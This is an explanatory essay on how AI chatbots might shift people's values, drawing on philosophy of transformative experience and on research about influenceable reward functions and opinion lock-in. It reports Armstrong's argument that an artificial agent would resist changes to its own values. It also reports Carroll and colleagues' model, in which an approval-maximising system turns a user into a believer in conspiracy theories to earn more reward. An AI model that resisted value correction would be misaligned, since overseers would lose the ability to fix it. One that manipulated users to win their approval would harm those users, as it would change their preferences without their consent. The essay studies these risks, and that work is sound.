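Suppose a chatbot leads a woman to care more about her career than her friends. She may be happy with the result, which makes it hard to say whether the chatbot harmed her. If it had instead got her to put her career first by lying, for example by telling her that her friends disliked her, the harm would be clear. She would have given up friendships she valued because of a lie, and she would say so herself once she learned the truth.

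This difficulty mostly concerns harm to the person influenced. If the police arrest an innocent man because of a neighbour's report, he suffers equally whether the neighbour believed a lie or had stopped caring about innocent people. Harm to others depends on how many bad decisions each kind of change leads to, and how bad they are.

### Judging a life by values that have changed

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government "nudge", which steers people's choices without restricting them, is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. This test is hard to apply when the nudge changes the values people judge by. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) gives the example of someone who slightly prefers a life without children. The government nudges him into adopting a child, whom he comes to love. The numbers below stand for how much he values each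 life.

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| By his values before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| By his values after adopting | 4 | 128 |

Adopting made his life 4 points worse by his old values and 124 points better by his new ones. He will approve of the nudge if someone asks him afterwards, but only because it changed his values.

Now suppose that adopting would not change his values, and that the government lies about how much money it gives to parents. He expects a parent's life to be worth 20 to him, adopts, and finds it is worth 8. He values a life without children at 12 both before and after adopting, so his earlier and later selves agree that the lie made him worse off.

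Pettigrew proposes that people choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, by taking a weighted average of how much each would value the outcome. If the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying childless scores 12, because his values wouldn't change, so by this test the nudge was legitimate after all.

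Averaging can also count against a change that people approve of. Suppose someone values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120 before having a child, but at only 12 and 8 afterward. They prefer parenthood at both times, but having the child leaves them much less satisfied with life. If the earlier values get three-quarters of the weight, parenthood averages 99, less than the 120 for staying childless.

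A thorough persuader could still exploit the method. In the first example, adoption comes out as the better choice if the man gives his future self just over one-thirtieth of the weight. A chatbot that made people adore whatever life it steered them into would pass this test nearly every time. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, which could exclude a change towards cruelty but not one towards a harmless obsession.

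The philosopher L. A. Paul also objects that averaging treats a person's future self like a third party and assumes that we can compare how strongly the two selves value things (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that Thaler and Sunstein's test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way. They think measures of welfare may settle some of these cases. For example, if the career woman has become lonely and ill, that counts against the change even if she wouldn't undo it.

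### Values that protect themselves

People may also defend their new values. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains why with a thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and knows the pill would make him a murderer. Armstrong (2015) uses similar reasoning in *Motivated Value Selection* to argue that an artificial agent with almost any values would try to prevent further changes to them. It might even avoid asking a question if the answer could change its values.

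If someone slipped Gandhi the pill without his knowledge, he would want to kill people, so he would refuse the antidote. Someone with a false belief usually has no such reason to refuse a correction, because acting on false information makes it harder to get what they want.

The argument also gives people a reason to resist influence in the first place, but only if they expect it. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a woman asking a chatbot about a job offer doesn't expect the conversation to affect how much she cares about her friends.

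Yet people don't guard their values as strictly as this argument implies. They go to university, move abroad and have children, knowing that these things may change what they care about. They also care about how their values form. Pettigrew describes people who want to be the author of their own lives, and who would object to a nudge even if they liked the result. The career woman might enjoy her job and still be furious to learn that a company had tuned its chatbot to make users more ambitious. Her commitment to shaping her own life would have survived the change, and it would give her a reason to reconsider her other values.

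This reply shows that people don't always defend their changed values, but it depends on her finding out about the influence and caring enough about it. A persuader who changes her other values might also weaken her wish to run her own life. Or she might not mind, like most people in the shopping experiment when they learned that an AI system had steered their choice of book.

### When changing someone's values is legitimate

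Guarding values too strictly would also do harm. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. But he might later give them up for good reasons, and she would then be loyal to a younger version of him who had been wrong.

Paul's work explains why people can't settle such matters by consenting in advance. A *transformative experience*, in her sense, teaches a person something they could not have known without it and changes their core preferences. Becoming a parent is her main example. Consent is even harder when the change is gradual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of falling in love, a smile, a coffee and a dinner don't each transform a person, but a relationship of several decades does. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may likewise agree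 to each conversation without ever agreeing to their combined effect.

The philosopher Agnes Callard puts more emphasis on the person's own effort. In her account of *aspiration*, people work towards values they cannot yet fully understand. Someone who wants to appreciate wine, for instance, starts without knowing what there is to appreciate, and keeps trying. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that approving of a value is not enough to acquire it. A feminist may conclude that she ought to care about political activism and still be indifferent to it. Parents, teachers and lovers can help, but they "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity. A chatbot could do the same, for example by helping a student keep reading difficult poetry until she enjoys it.

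Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges whether a change is legitimate by how far people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One goes to concerts because he suspects he is missing something. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and gradually becomes obsessed. Ammann considers the third case ambiguous, and much AI influence probably resembles it.

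A legitimate change in values can still be harmful. For example, a man could freely and patiently teach himself to despise the poor. We can use Ammann's test to judge whether anyone wronged him, but we would have to judge separately how his new values affect others.

Other researchers have proposed standards for developers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that changes in people's preferences should be coherent, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by those people on reflection. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds disclosure and reversibility, and sets stricter requirements for systems with more power over people's preferences.

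Endorsement is the weakest of these standards, because the man nudged into adopting would also endorse the change in himself. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used on real conversations has this problem, since it counted a change as genuine moral learning if the user had thought about the AI's view and felt that the new position was authentically theirs. A successful manipulator might produce that feeling too. Disclosure and reversibility are more useful because an outsider can check whether a company told its users what it was doing and left them able to reverse the change.

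### Training AI to satisfy preferences it can change

Developers often train AI systems to earn approval, such as clicks or good ratings. A system can earn more approval either by serving people better or by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the consequences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They started from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an AI system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and the system tries to collect as much reward as possible. In their version, the reward for a step, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), is how a person in cognitive state θ judges action *a*, which takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′. The action can also change θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions.

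In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, who gives it 100 points for each theory after that. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him theories ties with doing nothing after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead, and counts Bob's approval at each step, will convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

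Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | The flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system may prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons |
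| The judgements the person would have come to without the system | The system can't help people to improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how their judgements develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | The system may still use clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
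| One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person for the worse |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must find the system at least as good as none | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The rule that uses the person's judgement at the start can still give a system a reason to influence them, as Carroll and colleagues show by adapting another of Parfit's examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition will talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

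Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time roughly follow the first of these rules. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, which is closer to the second. Flattery or a false air of authority in the reply may already have influenced the rater by then.

The model treats beliefs and values alike, since θ includes both. Bob's case seems easy because we assume that the conspiracy theories are false and therefore trust his original judgement. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. For example, the system might be a tutor, and Bob a boy who hates books until the tutor makes him read one. If Bob before the influence and Bob after it disagree only about facts, we can use evidence to decide which to trust, but if they disagree about what matters, someone has to make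 a moral judgement.

Carroll and colleagues built their examples to prove that each flaw is possible, so the examples don't show how often real systems go wrong. Several of the rules also require knowing how a person would have developed without the system, which is hard to establish when the person's friends and newspapers use the system too. And the model can't directly represent a person's wishes about how their own preferences should change, like the career woman's anger at the company. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved these problems.

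### One terrible decision or many slightly worse ones

A false belief endangers other people most when someone powerful acts on it at once. An officer who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back, and correcting him an hour later won't undo the decision. His values may be decent, as in Buchanan's argument about atrocities.

The harm from a changed value is more likely to come from many small decisions. Suppose an assistant makes people care slightly less about others, so that one in a hundred of their decisions affecting other people turns out worse (the numbers here are invented). Someone who makes ten decisions a week that affect others would make about five worse ones a year, and 100 million users would make about 500 million. Most would be trivial, such as not ringing a sick aunt, but if one in a million did serious harm, that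 would be about 500 cases a year.

A change in values tends to affect more decisions than a change in beliefs, but a false belief about a whole nationality can also affect many. And a general who has stopped caring about civilians can kill as many with one order as a general who wrongly thinks they have left. But the mistaken general would want someone to stop him, whereas the callous one already knows the civilians are there, so his staff can't change his mind by correcting his facts.

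### The same influence on everyone at once

Parents, priests and teachers each influence a limited number of people, and they often disagree. A single AI model can talk to hundreds of millions. Suppose 100 million people each have a 1 percent chance of a harmful change. If the chances are independent, about a million people will change, give or take a few thousand. If everyone uses one model that has a 1 percent chance of changing them all, the average is still a million, but the actual number will be either zero or 100 million. The second case is much worse for harms that need many people at once, such as electing a tyrant, and if the change happens, few unaffected people are left who might notice it.

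Errors of either kind can be correlated in this way. The most direct evidence for values comes from Rahman and colleagues, who tested chatbots from three competing companies and found that all three moved people's priorities in the same direction. The shift was brief, which is a strong objection to treating it as the start of a permanent change, but it was strongest while people were forming their judgements. If millions of people consult a chatbot before each important decision, the same temporary shift could recur each time.

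Teng and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to push people in different directions, so the more lasting changes they measured are not evidence that ordinary assistants push everyone the same way. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites research showing that models produce similar outputs and that people's language is becoming more like the models'. But people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its priorities, so this research too is only indirect evidence about values.

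### Could a whole population get stuck?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which AI learns from people and people learn from AI. It defines *lock-in* as one set of ideas becoming dominant and staying that way while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking imperfect measurements and, without the AI system, would get closer and closer to the true value. The AI system pools the users' opinions and reports the result to all of them. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the system earlier, so they count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass this confidence back to the system.

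Whether the error grows depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ<sub>1</sub> the weight the AI system gives to each user's opinion, and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The users become certain of a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1,

and otherwise they approach the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Only about 1 percent of each user's confidence survives the round trip, but the system collects it from 100 people.

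With millions of users the threshold looks very small, but Qiu and colleagues caution that people give less weight to each opinion as the group gets larger. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything AI systems learn from sources other than people, which both work against lock-in. It also assumes that users never realise the system is repeating their own views back to them.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on subjects such as population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted a supposed expert that was actually summarising their own opinions. On all four subjects tested, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme, though real people might defer less to the expert.

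The researchers looked for evidence from actual use in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. If the feedback loop exists, variety should also decline faster after each update that trains a model on newer human data. On the main measure, it did so after all three updates they could study. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six versions of the analysis found a faster decline, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

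Other things may have changed around the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The variety of ideas in people's messages is also a poor measure of what they value, since two people who both ask about abortion may want opposite laws.

The mathematical result applies only to questions with a true answer. A population that got stuck on a false answer could still find evidence against it, and the developer could then correct the model for every user at once. If a whole population's values had shifted, the values of the developer's staff would probably have shifted too. The staff would have to learn that anything was wrong from people who had used AI less, or from earlier generations' writing about their values, and they might find both old-fashioned.
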